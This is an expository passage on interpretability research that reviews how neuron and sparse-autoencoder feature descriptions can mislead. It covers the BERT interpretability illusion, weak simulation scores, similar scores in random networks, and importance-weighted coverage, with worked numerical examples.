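The texts that activate a unit most can share a theme by accident. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four sets of sentences for those that most activated individual units in the language model BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from online novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who saw only one set would have had a clear but misleading description of the unit.

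Annotators then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether a group contained strong examples or random sentences. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are often close neighbours with a shared topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the edge of one dataset have little in common with those at the edge of another.

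These "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence, so the experiment is better evidence against the method than against neurons in MLP layers. The experiment also found some stable meanings. When each neuron was paired with each common token, 23–30% of pairs showed the token becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose within a single dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

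*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that promote one particular next token, especially when the examples come from varied sources. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that the texts that activate a feature most strongly also don't show whether it is reliably active on similar texts. A feature may be active on ten sentences about baseball and inactive on a thousand other baseball sentences, and a reader who sees only the ten will call it a baseball feature.

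### Scoring the descriptions

The usual scores miss many of these mistakes, although testing a description on new text should catch them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of neurons with descriptions. They wrote new sentences that fitted each description and collected text that activated each neuron.

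On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fitted its description, and the description fitted 50% of the text that activated the neuron. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The combined F1 score was 0.56, and its correlation with the original score was −0.1. All 300 original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation.

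The original score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

#### Whether the described neurons affect the concept

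Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model uses. For a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is", they replaced the activations of a set of neurons with those from a prompt about another country, then checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. They ran similar tests for numbers and verbs.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. The exception was numbers, where the descriptions did better than chance. But neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept's tokens had far larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the total effect.

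Part of that advantage is automatic, since swapping the values of neurons that are inactive on these tokens changes nothing. The experiment shows that the automated descriptions often failed to identify the neurons that responded to a concept, and that those neurons did matter as a group. It is not evidence that coherent neurons are unimportant. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

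#### Harder tests

Test excerpts that closely resemble the activating ones can show that a feature's description is too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that resemble a feature's activating sentences but don't activate it. Tests with these sentences revealed biases in existing methods of writing descriptions. They also improved the descriptions by breaking each one into components and revising it repeatedly.

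Suppose a feature is active only on code in the Dart programming language, but its description is "computer code". A test has 50 excerpts of Dart and 50 random excerpts, two of which contain other code. A judge who uses the description to predict which excerpts activate the feature will be right on 98 of the 100. If the 50 random excerpts are replaced with Python code, the same judge will be right on only 50.

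*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a real example of this. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but it actually responded to Dart code, and texts written to fit the description didn't activate it at all.

A broad description can also fit many features at once, which McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*). If 50 features all have the description "computer code", each may score well against random text, and a count of explained features will include all 50. But the shared description doesn't explain how the features differ or why the model would need more than one.

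#### Replacing features with their descriptions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested feature descriptions by how well they preserve the model's predictions. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at each token. A language model used each feature's description and the text to predict the feature's activation. They then replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, which they rescaled so that each feature was active about as often as normal.

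Replacing every feature gave about the same loss as setting the transcoder's whole output to zero, so the descriptions together preserved almost none of what the layer contributes. Replacing only some of the features did less damage when they were the ones with the best detection scores than when they were chosen at random, so the scores did measure something useful.

The main problem was false positives. The descriptions wrongly predicted activity on about 20% of inactive examples, while the average feature is active on only one token in 1,024. If a description also identifies 80% of the real activations, it will be right 80% of the time on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples. But on ordinary text, about 99.6% of the tokens it marks as active will be inactive.

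Tigges and colleagues had much better results with simulated neurons, but they replaced only one at a time.

#### Scores that are too low

A unit can also be coherent without having a good description, because the explainer may fail to put the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoided this problem by asking people to pick the odd one out of five excerpts, four of which activate a feature. The participants, who were the researchers themselves, were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the 105 features and below 30% on only one in seven.

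These odd ones out were not chosen to resemble the other excerpts, so the test is fairly easy. Still, it suggests that low-scoring descriptions can make a dictionary look less coherent than it is. Scores based only on inputs also understate the coherence of features whose pattern is in their output, such as Paulo and colleagues' reputation feature.

### Good scores in untrained networks

Even an accurate description shows only that a unit's activity follows a pattern, and the pattern may come from the text instead of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

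In the larger models, features from the trained and random networks had similar fuzzing scores. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that the coherence depends on each token having a consistent vector. A random network still gives the word "because" the same starting vector every time, and its layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to learn a "because" feature. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation in toy models, but they also found support for the possibility that random layers make activations sparser. They leave open which matters more.

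A random network predicts text very poorly, so a coherent feature found in one isn't evidence of a learned computation. Coherence alone therefore can't show that a trained model uses a feature.

The result has important limits:

- In the smallest models, random networks did score lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random models with one layer.
- Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers that play chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.
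- The features themselves differed. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, which the interpretability scores didn't reflect.

Heap and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a random network and reporting both scores. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

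*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to the SAE, with results similar to those Shi and colleagues cite for barely trained SAEs. Ablations need controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that even a correct label and a successful intervention together don't show that the model normally uses a feature.

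### Dropping small effects

Circuit analyses usually keep the features with the largest effects and drop the rest before anyone tries to describe them. This makes a circuit readable, but many small effects can add up. Suppose 20 features each contribute 1 unit to an answer and another 1,000 contribute 0.02 each. Each group contributes 20 units, but a cutoff at 0.05 removes the second group entirely. If people can describe 18 of the remaining 20 features, the circuit looks 90% interpretable, although their descriptions cover only 45% of the total contribution.

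If features with larger effects are easier to describe, as Marks and colleagues found, then dropping those with smaller effects before judging interpretability raises the share of features that seem interpretable. Reporting the combined effect of the dropped features would show how much the analysis left out. Researchers would need to measure it by ablating those features together, since large positive and negative contributions might cancel when added.

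### The headline percentage

The final number is often the share of features that people or an automated judge consider interpretable. Like Cammarata's count of poles, it gives every unit the same weight. Suppose an SAE has 100 features and 80 are coherent. Ablating each coherent feature has an effect of 0.5, and ablating each of the other 20 has an effect of 3.

| | Features | Effect of each | Total effect |
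|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Incoherent | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| All | 100 | | 100 |

The coherent features make up 80% of the dictionary but have only 40% of the total effect. An importance-weighted measure of coverage would report the second figure:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,|e_i|}{\sum_i |e_i|}$$

Here $e_i$ is the effect of ablating feature $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the feature has an accepted description and 0 if not.

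Weighted coverage is also less sensitive to dictionary size. Suppose a larger SAE splits each of the 80 coherent features into ten narrower ones, each with a tenth of the original effect, and leaves the other 20 unchanged. The share of coherent features rises from 80% to 800/820, or 98%, but weighted coverage stays at 40%.

Neither figure includes the reconstruction error. If removing the error had an effect of 50 on the same scale, the coherent features would account for 40/150, or 27%, of the new total.

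#### Limits of a weighted sum

Weighted coverage can differ from the share of behaviour that researchers understand. Features' effects don't simply add up, so features with backups get too little weight. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If one feature raises an answer's logit by 6 and another lowers it by 5, they contribute 11 to the sum but together raise the logit by only 1.

The figure also depends on the readout and, as with the Hebrew feature, on the test inputs, so researchers should report coverage separately for different kinds of input.

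Treating each description as either right or wrong is also a simplification. A better $c_i$ would be the share of the ablation damage that simulated activations reverse, as in the neuron tests by Tigges and colleagues. A description like "computer code" for the Dart feature would then have a low $c_i$, however well it separates code from random text.

Better arithmetic also can't fix an unreliable measurement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested whether the measures in SAEBench gave consistent results between repeated runs, agreed with known answers on artificial data, and could tell apart SAEs at different stages of training. Two measures failed more than one of these tests, and Chanin thinks they should not be used. One of them is the measure of targeted effect that Karvonen and colleagues use. The remaining measures were noisier than researchers had assumed.

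### When the remainder looks too large

Counting features can also exaggerate how much is unexplained. Suppose 20 of 100 features are coherent and have an effect of 4.5 each, while the other 80 have an effect of 0.125 each. By count, 80% of the features are unexplained, but they produce only 10% of the total effect.

Something like this may happen in ordinary SAEs. The SAE in the first table used 11,000 more features than the one that did the least damage, so many of its features may represent variation that hardly affects the output. If researchers can't describe those features, counting them overstates how much the gap in the explanation matters. The same is true of weak activations and large reconstruction errors that have little effect on the output.

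A blog post by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, reports a possible example involving feature absorption. Absorption occurs when a feature that seems to represent a general property is inactive on some inputs with that property because a more specific feature represents it instead. For example, a feature for words that start with L might be inactive on "lion" because a lion feature also carries that information. This leaves a gap in the general feature's description.

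The post compared two ways of detecting absorption for capitalisation. The standard measure, based on features' directions and activations, found absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for random directions. An older measure, which estimates features' effect on the model's answers, found none in 727 tokens tested on Gemma 2 2B or 273 on Gemma 2 9B. The absorption found by the standard measure therefore seems to have had no detectable effect on behaviour for this property. But the difference from random directions was small, and the older measure tests for a single substitute feature, so it could miss a role that several features share.
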